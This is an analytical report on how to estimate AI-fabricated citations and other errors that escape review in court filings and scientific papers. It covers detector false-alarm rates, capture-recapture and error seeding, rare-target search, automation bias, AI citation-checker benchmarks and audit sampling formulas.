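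In a Québec case, the errors came from the arbitrator, a private judge whom the parties choose. The arbitrator dismissed a claim for about 1.2 million Canadian dollars because it had missed a 90-day contractual deadline. The claimants' lawyers looked up the three court decisions on which the arbitrator relied and found that each citation led to a different judgment, according to Gluckstein's *An Algorithm Is Not an Arbitrator*. The Quebec Superior Court annulled the award on 22 April 2026. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes this as the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning. The invented sources mattered because they were central to the award. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* explains that the judge did not think every award with wrong citations had to be annulled.

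The losing side exposed the errors in three of these four disputes, and an appeal court did so in *Payne*. In all four, the errors came to light because someone continued to contest the case. When a person loses a divorce case because of an invented precedent and cannot afford an appeal, the error does not come to light this way.

Experts disagreed about how common this is. Peter Henderson, one of Liu's co-authors, told Belanger in July 2025 that probably only a few invented citations go overlooked, because opponents have a strong incentive to expose them. He said busier and less adversarial courts may miss more. John Browning, a retired Texas appeal judge, thought it "frighteningly likely" that more trial courts would adopt fake citations from draft orders. The *Payne* order came less than two months later.

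Henderson's argument depends on opponents checking. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes several who did not. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal court refused to award legal fees to lawyers who seem to have learned of their opponent's fabricated citations only from the court. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* reports that in *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, roughly half the cases in a brief were fake or wrongly labelled, and the judges asked the government's lawyer whether the government should have noticed. Opponents can evidently miss errors even in briefs that are full of them. How often this happens is still unknown, because a judge noticed the errors in all of these cases.

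### Random audits of court filings

To measure how many errors are never caught, researchers could take a random sample of filings, check every citation, and find out which errors the other side or the court had already noticed. No one appears to have published such a study. Pfefferkorn's analysis for Stanford CIS (2025) drew only on Charlotin's list.

Liu and colleagues came closer while building a test for citation-checking software. They sampled 1,000 excerpts from 245 briefs filed in federal appeal courts between 2012 and 2021, choosing old briefs because AI would not have written them. The mistakes their software found were typing errors, such as a citation to volume 216 of a law report for a case in volume 276, and they had remained in the briefs for years. Applying the same procedure to briefs from 2026 would give a first estimate of how many AI errors are in court files.

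Some judges may already have the necessary data. In *Bryan Garner on the discipline of getting caught*, Garner reports that Guido Calabresi, a federal appeal judge, has clerks check the citations in every brief before anyone considers its substance. If the clerks kept a tally of the errors they found, it would cover every brief that reaches him, not only the suspicious ones. Comparing that tally with the errors opponents had flagged would show how many the opponents missed.

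### Escapes in scientific papers

Science offers better measurements because reference lists are public and most publications are in searchable indexes. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They searched for each title in two large indexes and found 95.1% of them. They then used a language model to remove entries that were not academic works, and a second search with cleaned-up titles reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%. Finally, they looked for the remaining titles in Google Scholar.

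A title that none of these searches finds may still belong to a real work missing from the indexes, or the software may have garbled it. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimated the overall share of invented references instead of trying to classify each one. The unmatched share had been fairly stable until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so they subtracted that earlier level and treated only the excess as invented.

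| Collection | Contents | Invented references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | preprints in physics, mathematics and computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | preprints in biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | preprints in social science and law | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | published biomedical papers | 0.27% | 8,140 |

(A preprint is a paper that its authors post online before peer review.) If the trends continued to December, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

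The subtraction is sound if the share of real but unmatched references would otherwise have stayed the same. That might not be true in every field. AI researchers, for example, increasingly cite blog posts and software documentation, which the indexes cover badly. Within arXiv, fields with more signs of AI writing did have more unmatched references, but citing habits may also have changed most in those fields. The steep rise from mid-2024 is harder to attribute to citing habits or reference processing, because it also appears in biology and social science, in collections that process references in different ways. The increase is almost certainly real, but its exact size is less certain.

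The estimate could also be too low. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, but they also found a growing number of entries that exist in Google Scholar only because papers cite them. An invented reference would therefore pass their test if enough authors copied it. In *Twigg*, a citation in a court order similarly looked like proof that the case existed.

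Published papers contain only the errors that were not caught. To calculate what share of errors gets through, Zhao and colleagues also obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. Rejected manuscripts had a much higher rate of invented references than accepted ones, but far fewer manuscripts were rejected, so an estimated 78.8% of the invented references passed moderation. The moderators do not systematically check reference lists, and they stopped the rest by rejecting poor papers for other reasons.

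For journals, the researchers found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references. Of the invented references in the preprints, 85.3% remained in the published versions. This figure probably overstates how much gets past journals as a whole, because a preprint that every journal rejected has no published version to trace. It does suggest that peer review rarely removes invented references from papers that journals accept. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports that ACL 2026, a conference on language technology, found references to non-existent literature in more than 100 papers it had already accepted.

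Badalova and Mayr also summarise an audit that Topaz and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 2026. The audit found 4,046 fabricated citations in 2,810 biomedical papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated citation rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

These figures are far lower than Zhao's. In each of Zhao's four collections, including PubMed Central, the share of papers with an invented reference rose by at least two percentage points, about nine times Topaz's rate for 2025. The difference comes partly from the methods. Topaz and colleagues could check only the 97.1 million references, out of 125.6 million, that had a standard identifier such as a DOI (a permanent code for a publication). They counted a citation as fabricated only if the identifier did not match it and no major database had the title. Their count of 4,046 is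 therefore best read as a minimum, and Zhao's figure as an estimate of the total that depends on the baseline.

### When the audit is wrong

*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) shows how badly such a measurement can fail. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models led to no real work. İlter repeated the audit because a reader asked how that number fitted the paper's own breakdown of errors. In the new version, from November, the rate is 0.14%, or 13 fabricated references among the 9,012 that could be checked.

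The first audit used software to read the references from PDF files. Extracting text from a PDF often deletes spaces, so the software joined DOIs to the words that followed them, failed to find the resulting codes and recorded them as invented. It also mistook fragments of tables for references, and it extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers. None of the 939 citations it flagged as phantoms were fabricated, and nine of the 13 real fabrications were in papers it could not read.

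For the second audit, İlter took the references from the authors' source files and examined 326 doubtful ones individually. Most of the fabrications were mixtures of real elements. One had the correct arXiv number of a well-known paper but invented authors and a longer title, so a lookup of the number would have confirmed it. The new rate also has weaknesses, because no second person checked the verdicts and İlter judged 280 of the 326 without an individual search. But even if all four references that İlter could not resolve were fabricated, the rate would be only 0.19%.

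Zhao's method is less prone to this kind of mistake. Software that garbles 17% of references in 2025 papers would probably have garbled about the same share in 2021 papers, so subtracting the 2021 rate would have removed most of these errors. İlter's first audit couldn't make this correction because it had no earlier papers for comparison.

### False alarms when errors are rare

İlter's second audit also began with an automated search, which flagged 49 references as possible fabrications. Only five of the 49 were fabricated, although the search wrongly flagged just 0.5% of the genuine references. It also missed eight of the 13 fabrications because their titles resembled those of real works.

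Any detector has this difficulty when errors are rare. Take 10,000 references, of which 14 are fabricated, and software that detects 90% of fabrications and raises a false alarm on 1% of genuine references. It correctly flags about 13 of the 14, but it also flags 1% of the other 9,986, which is about 100. Only about 13 of the 113 flags are right. In general,

share of flags that are right = *p* × *r* ÷ (*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*),

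where *p* is the error rate, *r* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. The table applies the same software to three of the error rates reported so far.

| 10,000 references from | Error rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| İlter's survey papers | 0.14% | 13 | 100 | 11% |
| SSRN preprints, August 2025 | 1.91% | 172 | 98 | 64% |
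| Legal drafts by GPT-5.1 | 6.57% | 591 | 93 | 86% |

The same software, used in all three rows, looks reliable on raw AI drafts but unreliable on published papers, where its false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.13% for even half of its flags to be correct.

Current tools are nowhere near that. Badalova and Mayr tested five of them on 104 references, 33 of which had problems. The most sensitive tool, RefChecker, found 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good references. The tool with the fewest false alarms still flagged 20 good references and missed 15 bad ones. The test was small and its references came from only three documents, so false-alarm rates may be lower on ordinary papers, but they would have to be hundreds of times lower.

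How much false alarms matter depends on how the flags are used. The software in the example saves a lot of time for someone who checks each flag by hand. At three minutes per reference, checking 113 flags takes less than six hours, compared with 500 hours for all 10,000 references. But a researcher who counts every flag as an error would badly overstate the error rate, publishing 1.1% instead of 0.14%.

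A researcher who knows the false-alarm rate can correct for it:

error rate = (share flagged − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*)

With the figures above, this gives back 0.14%. But the answer rises to 0.25% if the researcher assumes that *f* is 0.9% when it is really 1.0%, and falls to 0.03% if the researcher assumes 1.1%. Zhao's baseline serves as an estimate of *f*, so the same sensitivity applies. If the share of genuine but unmatched references on arXiv had risen by 0.1 percentage points since 2022, about a quarter of the estimated 0.39% would be genuine references.

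### A few bad documents or many slightly bad ones?

How errors are distributed affects how many escape, because a reader who finds one obvious fake often checks everything else. Zhao and colleagues found that errors were spread thinly across papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with at least half their references unmatched rose by only 0.1 percentage points, while the share with up to 10% unmatched rose by 3.6 points. Topaz's count also suggests a thin spread, with an average of 1.4 fabricated citations per affected paper. İlter concluded that errors were concentrated in a few papers, since two of the 50 papers contained 11 of the 13 fabrications.

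The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because fabrications can be concentrated in a few papers and still be hard to find in any of them. The two worst papers in İlter's study had seven fabrications among 336 references and four among 194, about 2% each, so Zhao would count both as lightly affected. A reader who looked up ten random references in the worst paper would have had about a one-in-five chance of finding a fabrication. The clustering also makes İlter's overall rate less certain than its stated range of 0.08% to 0.25%, because that range treats each reference as independent and two papers largely determine the result.

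Court cases look much more concentrated, with 11 bad citations out of 15 in *Shahid* and about half in *Perez-Castillo*. Some of this is probably an effect of how errors come to light. If readers have a chance *q* of noticing each invented citation, a brief with *k* of them gets caught with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If *q* is 10%, a brief with one invented citation is caught 10% of the time and a brief with 11 is caught 69% of the time, so the second is about seven times as likely to enter the record. A typical undetected brief may therefore have one or two bad citations among dozens of good ones, even though such briefs are less prominent in the court decisions.

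### Estimating the errors that everyone missed

Two methods can estimate how many errors remain in a document without anyone finding them all. Ecologists developed the first, capture-recapture, to count animals that they cannot see all at once. Two reviewers check the same document separately. Suppose the first finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and six are on both lists. The first reviewer found six of the second reviewer's ten errors, which suggests a detection rate of 60%. If 12 errors are 60% of the total, there are about 20:

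estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together the reviewers found 16 different errors (12 + 10 − 6), so about four remain unseen. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small. If the lists had shared five errors instead of six, the estimate would be 24 errors in total, with seven unseen.

The method needs reviewers who work independently. In *Payne*, the prosecutor had the court's list of nine before searching for more, so the overlap between the two lists would not measure how thorough either search was. The reviewers must also agree on what an error is, because a false alarm on one list lowers the overlap and inflates the estimate. In principle, researchers could also compare Charlotin's list with the decisions that Westlaw and Lexis have marked. If they knew how many decisions appear on more than one list, they could estimate how many written decisions all three had missed, but not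 how many errors no judge wrote about.

The second method, error seeding, needs only one reviewer. Someone plants errors in a document, keeps a list of them, and counts how many the reviewer finds. If the reviewer finds 16 of 20 planted errors, the detection rate is 80%. If the reviewer also finds 12 real errors, there were probably 15 in total, which leaves three uncaught. Someone must then remove the planted errors, so the method is a poor choice for a document due the same day, such as a court brief.

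Liu and colleagues used seeding to test their citation-checking software. Their test set has 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 are wrong, and they planted most of the wrong ones themselves. They replaced a word or two in a quotation with synonyms, changed a page number, or swapped a case name for the name of another real case. They made each name change throughout the brief so that the software could not find the error by comparing two mentions. Misrepresented cases were the hardest to plant convincingly, so the researchers added 300 summaries of court decisions written by language models, and checked each summary by hand.

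Both methods assume that the errors found resemble those missed. Seeding underestimates the remaining errors if the planted errors are easier to spot than the genuine ones. In an early run, Liu and colleagues' software found every planted non-existent case but only 18.2% of the wrong page numbers, mainly because free databases often lack the official page numbering. A tester who had planted only non-existent cases would have measured a detection rate of 100% and concluded that no errors were left.

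Capture-recapture also underestimates the total when some errors are hard for everyone to find. Suppose the document in the example also contains ten misrepresented cases that neither reviewer has the expertise to recognise. The reviewers still find 12 and 10 errors with six in common, and the estimate is still 20, but the true total is 30 and the number unseen is 14 instead of four. The estimate can be too low even when reviewers sometimes find the hard errors. If two reviewers each catch 90% of ten easy errors and 10% of 20 hard ones, they will on average find 11 each with about eight in common. The estimate is then about 15, half the true total of 30.

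Using two programs instead of two people can make this worse, because the programs may miss the same errors. If two programs had both used the rule from İlter's first automated search, they would have found the same five fabrications. Capture-recapture would then have estimated a total of 5 × 5 ÷ 5 = 5, implying that none had been missed, although the papers contained eight more.

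## How well do people and software catch errors when they look?

The lawyer in the earlier example caught 80% of the wrong citations they checked. Real detection rates vary widely, even for one person doing one job, and they are hard to measure when errors are rare. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of a workload in which 2% of items are defective. A random sample of 100 items contains about two defects, so a single miss changes the estimated detection rate by 50 percentage points. Most of the studies below therefore use planted errors, which allow more precise estimates, but real errors may be easier or harder to find.

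### Why people miss rare errors

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for targets in simulated baggage scans. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a larger gap in data from a screening game. Players found 92% of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players also had less practice with the rarest items, which may explain part of the gap.

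Rarity could make people worse at telling targets from harmless objects, or it could make them demand more evidence before they report one. Signal detection theory separates the two with a pair of formulas:

sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)

criterion: *c* = −½ × [*z*(*h*) + *z*(*f*)]

Here *h* is the detection rate, *f* is the false-alarm rate, and *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A searcher who finds 93% of targets and raises false alarms on 7% of harmless images has a sensitivity (*d′*) of 2.95 and a criterion (*c*) of 0. If the same searcher becomes more reluctant to report anything, the detection rate might fall to 70% and the false-alarm rate to 0.8%. Sensitivity would still be 2.95, but the criterion would rise to 0.95.

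*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons of rare and common targets from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was 1.8 standard deviations stricter, but their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, barely differed (0.13 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that included zero). Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not differ significantly from novices. The true shift in criterion is probably smaller than 1.8, because the largest studies found the smallest shifts and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

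The shift was about one standard deviation larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, since the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find. A lawyer who checks citations rarely gets such prompt feedback, so the laboratory figures may exaggerate the effect on legal work. Caruso and colleagues also describe the opposite effect in experiments where people sorted ambiguous items into categories without feedback. When one category became rare, people began to apply it more loosely. A reviewer who rarely sees a misrepresented case might start to flag harmless paraphrases.

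The effect on citation checking probably depends on the step. A database search for an invented case usually gives a clear result, so a stricter criterion changes little. Whether an opinion supports a sentence is often a matter of degree, and a reviewer who expects every citation to be sound may accept doubtful ones. People also stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets present on either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the misses to another cause, wandering attention.

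When errors are rarer, fewer are missed overall. At Wolfe's rates, people would miss 35 targets in 1,000 images containing 500 targets, and three in 1,000 images containing ten. A fiftyfold drop in targets therefore reduces misses only about twelvefold. If citation checkers behave similarly, better AI models will reduce the errors that get through by a smaller proportion than the errors in the drafts.

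People miss more targets when targets are rare, and attempts to remove this effect have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven manipulations that Wolfe's group tried, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection. They also raised false alarms, as would happen if people became more willing to report a target. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting images with known cancers did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

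### Automation bias

People can miss errors in AI drafts even when the errors are common. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed and edited 18 AI-written replies to patients' messages, four of which contained errors. On average the physicians let through two-thirds of the replies with errors, and only one physician corrected all four.

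Errors appeared in 22% of the replies, so rarity probably doesn't explain why physicians left them in. According to epocrates, physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty replies without any edits, so in roughly another quarter of cases they changed the text but still left the error in. An edited draft is therefore weak evidence that somebody verified it.

Ninety percent of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, which suggests automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's answer. But AI wrote all 18 drafts, so the study cannot show that the physicians would have done better with a colleague's drafts. It also cannot show whether fluent wording caused the misses, because that would require a comparison with clumsy drafts containing the same errors.

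Experiments that vary whether the AI is right provide a more direct test. In a mammography study described by Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions from an AI system. They then rated about 80% of the images correctly when its suggestion was right, but only 20% to 46% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists, who did best when the AI was wrong, misrated more than half of those images. In a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals, summarised in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline, while correct advice greatly improved it.

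Training does not fully protect people from being misled by AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy could choose whether to consult a language model. Sánchez reports that erroneous advice still misled them. Explaining a recommendation doesn't reliably help either, and can increase trust in a wrong one.

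*Cognitive reshaping* also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. If that holds for legal work, people will be least likely to catch misrepresented cases, which take the longest to check.

People can also defer too little. In another randomized trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and those without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. The physicians with access must often have passed over correct suggestions. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from reliance comes from single or limited studies and does not establish how large or lasting the effect is. That seems right for the exact percentages, but the direction of the effect is better supported because studies with several different designs found it.

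Review can work well when the reviewer has independent knowledge of the facts. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician can compare the note with their memory of the appointment, but a lawyer who has never read the cited case has nothing to compare the draft with. Even clinicians struggle to notice omissions, because nothing on the page looks wrong.

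Few comparable figures exist for lawyers. The closest come from Verma, who asked three legal analysts with litigation experience to judge 23 citations from court opinions and 23 from briefs, some of them deliberately altered. The analysts agreed with the expected answers 88% of the time on opinions and 84% on briefs. A busy lawyer probably couldn't do much better, because the analysts knew their task was to judge each citation and had no AI verdict to rely on.

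### Software that checks legal citations

Liu and colleagues held back 390 of the 1,300 excerpts in their citation test set, LePhantomCite, for testing and gave several AI models tools to search CourtListener and the web. With these tools, GPT-5, a model from August 2025, found 84.4% of the errors, compared with 58.2% without them. They later tested the newer Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software.

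| Type of error | Number in the full set | Found by GPT-5 | Found by Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | 158 | 100% | 93.5% |
| Wrong case name | 189 | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page reference | 177 | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Altered quotation | 167 | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented case | 416 | 83.2% | 66.4% |

The perfect score on non-existent cases may overstate how reliably invented cases can be detected. Liu and colleagues made up these citations using law reports that do not exist, such as a fourth series of the *California Reporter*. An AI system that invents a case can just as easily place it in a real series, where a failed search might only mean that the database is incomplete. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 25% of the genuine citations missing from CourtListener, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9%.

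GPT-5 found more errors of every type, but Liu and colleagues rank Opus 4.8 higher on their main measure, the F1 score. F1 combines recall (the detection rate) with precision, which is the share of flags that are right:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

GPT-5's precision was only 40.8%, and its F1 was 55.0%. Opus 4.8 had a precision of 76.1% and a recall of 62.8%, for an F1 of 68.8%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two, and a program cannot score high by flagging everything.

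F1 weights precision and recall equally, which a lawyer may not. For every 100 wrong citations, GPT-5 would raise about 207 flags and find 84 errors, while Opus 4.8 would raise about 83 flags and find 63. Someone would have to check about six more flags for each additional error GPT-5 finds, which would take between 17 minutes and almost two hours at the earlier estimates of 3 to 19 minutes per citation. Many lawyers would accept this to avoid a sanction, so GPT-5 could be the better choice for a brief despite its lower F1. Both programs would have lower precision on most real filings, where errors are rarer than in the test set.

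Real briefs would also be harder to check because they are longer. The excerpts typically contained two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000. Even on the excerpts, GPT-5 reached its 30-step limit 29.5% of the time, often after repeating searches that had already failed.

Wrong page references are hard to catch, and better databases would solve only part of the problem. Liu and colleagues blame page numbers missing from free databases. But when Verma gave 14 model configurations the text of the cited page, they still caught only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. They caught 93% to 100% of the citations that led to a different case altogether. The models tended to accept a page because it discussed the right topic, even if it did not support the claim.

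The sensitivity formula also helps compare Verma's models. The table shows three of them on court opinions, with *d′* calculated from the two percentages. The *d′* values are approximate because the false alarms come from all valid citations, including those without a page reference.

| Model | Wrong pages caught | False alarms | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.3% | 11.9% | 1.39 |
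| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 1.39 |

GPT-4o has the highest detection rate of all 14 configurations, but it is much worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 at telling good citations from bad. Those two are equally good at this and differ only in how readily they flag citations. Verma made the models flag citations more readily by telling them to verify support on the cited page, which raised detection by 10 to 28 points on court opinions but also increased false alarms.

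A detection rate reported without a false-alarm rate can make a useless tool look good. Badalova and Mayr tested five free reference checkers. One of them, HalRef, flagged 24 of 33 problematic references (73%), but it also flagged 53 of 71 good ones (75%). On that small test, HalRef's flags did not help distinguish bad references from good ones.

### Software that reviews whole documents

Finding errors in an argument is harder than checking its citations, because the program must first identify what to check. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to nine configurations of general AI models and two commercial review services. The best system, GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning, caught 71 errors and cost 30 cents per paper. Of the commercial services, Refine.ink caught 57 at about $50 per paper, and Reviewer3 caught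 30.

These percentages depend heavily on the choice of errors. Litvak's first set was too easy to distinguish between the models, so Litvak made subtler errors, many by deleting information. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors of graded severity in astrophysics and machine-learning papers, and almost every system caught more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones. The strongest caught 57% to 73% of the subtle errors. Two open-weight models caught less than 3% of all the errors planted in machine-learning papers, even though they were tuned to review such papers.

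Neither result includes a false-alarm rate. *To Err Is Human* (2025) measured precision as well, on published AI papers. Its checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes, doing best on formulas (66.7%) and worst on cross-references (53.8%). It also flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 randomly chosen papers, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them (83%). That is more than four mistakes per paper that authors and reviewers had missed, although many were minor. Of the 100 mistakes that either the researchers or the checker rated as substantive, both gave that rating to only 62.

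Effort also affects what software finds. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model reviewed AI-written drafts about companies' financial statements, and each lookup showed it one line of a statement. It caught none of the planted defects without a lookup, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. The first lookup helped most because the model chose a suspicious line, finding the defect about twice as often as a random choice would. Each later lookup added eight or nine percentage points. The model also checked more when told that errors were common, so a low expected error rate can reduce software's effort as well as people's.

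### When two checkers miss the same errors

A second check seems an obvious remedy for a detection rate of 70%. If the two checkers miss errors independently, the second catches 70% of what the first missed, and only 9% of the errors remain (30% × 30%). If both miss exactly the same errors, 30% remain and the second check achieves nothing. In general,

share of errors left = share the first checker misses × share of *those* that the second also misses.

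The second checker's usefulness therefore depends on its detection rate for the errors that the first checker missed, rather than its overall detection rate. The missed errors are likely to be the difficult ones.

In Litvak's test, running the same model three times found no additional errors, but using different systems did. GPT-5.5 missed 29 errors, and the other ten systems together found 22 of them. Refine.ink found more of these than any other system did, although three other models scored higher individually. All 11 systems missed the other seven errors. If the systems had missed errors independently, all 11 would have missed only about one error in 6,500.

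All seven were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission. A twelfth system of the same kind would probably not have helped, but a checklist of what every paper must contain might have, because the reviewer would then know what to look for.

Human reviewers also miss many of the same errors, though the overlap is less complete in the one case where it can be estimated. Between 13 and 15 of Biro's 20 physicians missed each faulty reply. Two of them chosen at random would both have missed a given error 41% to 55% of the time, close to the 44% expected if their misses were independent. A second physician would have caught about a third of what the first missed, but around half of the errors would still have reached patients. These estimates assume that the two work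 separately. If the second sees the first one's approval, that approval may have the same effect as a confident suggestion from a machine.

Combining different kinds of checkers looks more promising. Sánchez reports a Swedish trial with 105,934 participants that compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with the standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, and had the same false-alarm rate while requiring 44% less reading work. Cancer was rare in this trial, at about six detected cases per 1,000 women, so software can help with searches for rare targets, which people find hard. It is unclear from this result how much of the gain came from the AI making different mistakes from the radiologists and how much came from the AI being a good reader.

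The source used to check citations can matter as much as the checker. Of the opinions that Liu and colleagues' agents retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers. A second AI model that searches the same database will run into the same gaps, but a search in Westlaw or Lexis could fill many of them.

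## How much can checking a sample tell you?

A reviewer who has time to check only ten of the brief's 60 citations can still learn something about the other 50, as long as the ten are picked at random. Auditors routinely work this way. The international standard is ISA 530, which New Zealand's accounting standards body, the XRB, reproduces in *ISA (NZ) 530 Audit Sampling* (2011). It defines audit sampling as testing fewer than all of the items in a population, each of which has a chance of selection, to draw conclusions about the whole. Sampling risk is the risk that this conclusion differs from the one the auditor would have reached by applying the same test to every item.

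### The chance of missing every error

Suppose that a share *p* of the citations in a very large archive is wrong. A citation picked at random is correct with probability 1 − *p*. If the reviewer picks *n* of them and always recognises an error, the chance that all *n* are correct is

chance of missing every error = (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

A brief is too short for this formula, because each correct citation the reviewer sets aside makes the next one more likely to be wrong. Take a brief with three fabricated citations among its 60. The first pick is genuine with probability 57/60, the second with probability 56/59, and so on down to 48/51 for the tenth. Multiplied together, these give a 57% chance of missing all three, so checking ten citations finds at least one fabrication 43% of the time. For a document with *N* items and *K* errors,

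chance of missing every error = C(*N* − *K*, *n*) ÷ C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The formula divides the number of samples that contain no error by the number of all possible samples.

| Citations checked, out of 60 | 1 fabricated | 3 fabricated | 6 fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 43% | 68% |
| 20 | 33% | 71% | 92% |
| 30 | 50% | 88% | 99% |
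| 38 | 63% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 57 | 95% | almost 100% | 100% |

The percentages are the chances of finding at least one fabrication. If three citations are fabricated, the reviewer must check 38 to have a 95% chance. The large-archive formula would overstate this number as 59.

If only one of the 60 citations is fabricated, the reviewer needs to check 57 to have a 95% chance of finding it, so sampling saves almost no work. The chance of finding it after *n* checks is *n*/60, and each further check adds the same 1.7 percentage points.

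### Large archives and the rule of three

Samples are much more efficient when the question is about an error rate. If 1% of a large archive is wrong, the chance of drawing 299 correct citations in a row is 0.99<sup>299</sup>, or just under 5%. A reviewer who checks 299 and finds no errors can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. The size of the archive does not appear in the formula, so 299 checks are enough whether it contains 100,000 citations or ten million.

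A shortcut gives the same result without a calculator. The highest error rate that is still compatible with *n* clean items solves (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who reported no complications in a series of operations, but only for series of more than 30. A surgeon with 100 uneventful operations can rule out a complication rate above about 3%, but the rate could still be 2%.

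Researchers who check AI output sometimes conclude more from an error-free sample than it can support. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) describes an answer key for data from clinical trial protocols, built partly by a language model. Two experts reviewed 24 randomly chosen entries and agreed with all of them. They also split the model's 40 lowest-confidence entries and agreed with 35. The researchers estimated from these reviews that the key was about as accurate as one made entirely by hand. But finding no errors in 24 entries is compatible with an error rate of up to 11.7% among the entries outside the low-confidence group. The key may well be that accurate, but the sample is too small to show it.

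The rule of three also leaves out what the reviewer knew before the sample. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* criticises such bounds for this reason and warns that a deliberately cautious figure can backfire when someone uses it in a later decision. If reviewers had already checked 276 comparable entries by the same system without finding an error, the bound would fall to 1%, based on a total of 300 clean items.

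Prior knowledge can also make a clean sample less reassuring. At the 6.57% error rate that Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1, ten randomly chosen citations would all be correct about half the time. If the rate is known and errors are independent, a reviewer who finds no errors in ten citations learns nothing about the other 50 and should still expect about 3.3 errors among them. A clean sample is informative only to the extent that the reviewer was unsure of the rate or that errors tend to occur together.

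### When the checker can miss errors

All of these figures assume that a reviewer who looks at a wrong citation notices that it is wrong. With a detection rate *d*, the chance that a random item is both wrong and noticed is *p* × *d*, and the formula becomes

chance of finding no error = (1 − *p* × *d*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

People in the baggage experiments found roughly 70% of targets when targets were rare. To a reviewer who catches 70% of errors, a 1% error rate looks like 0.7%, so the reviewer needs 427 clean items instead of 299 to support the same claim.

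Imperfect checking has a larger effect on short documents. If a reviewer notices 70% of the fabrications they check, checking ten citations in the brief with three fabrications has a 31% chance of finding at least one, instead of 43%. A 95% chance requires 54 checks instead of 38. If the brief contains only one fabrication, the reviewer can't reach 95%, because even checking all 60 citations gives only a 70% chance of finding it.

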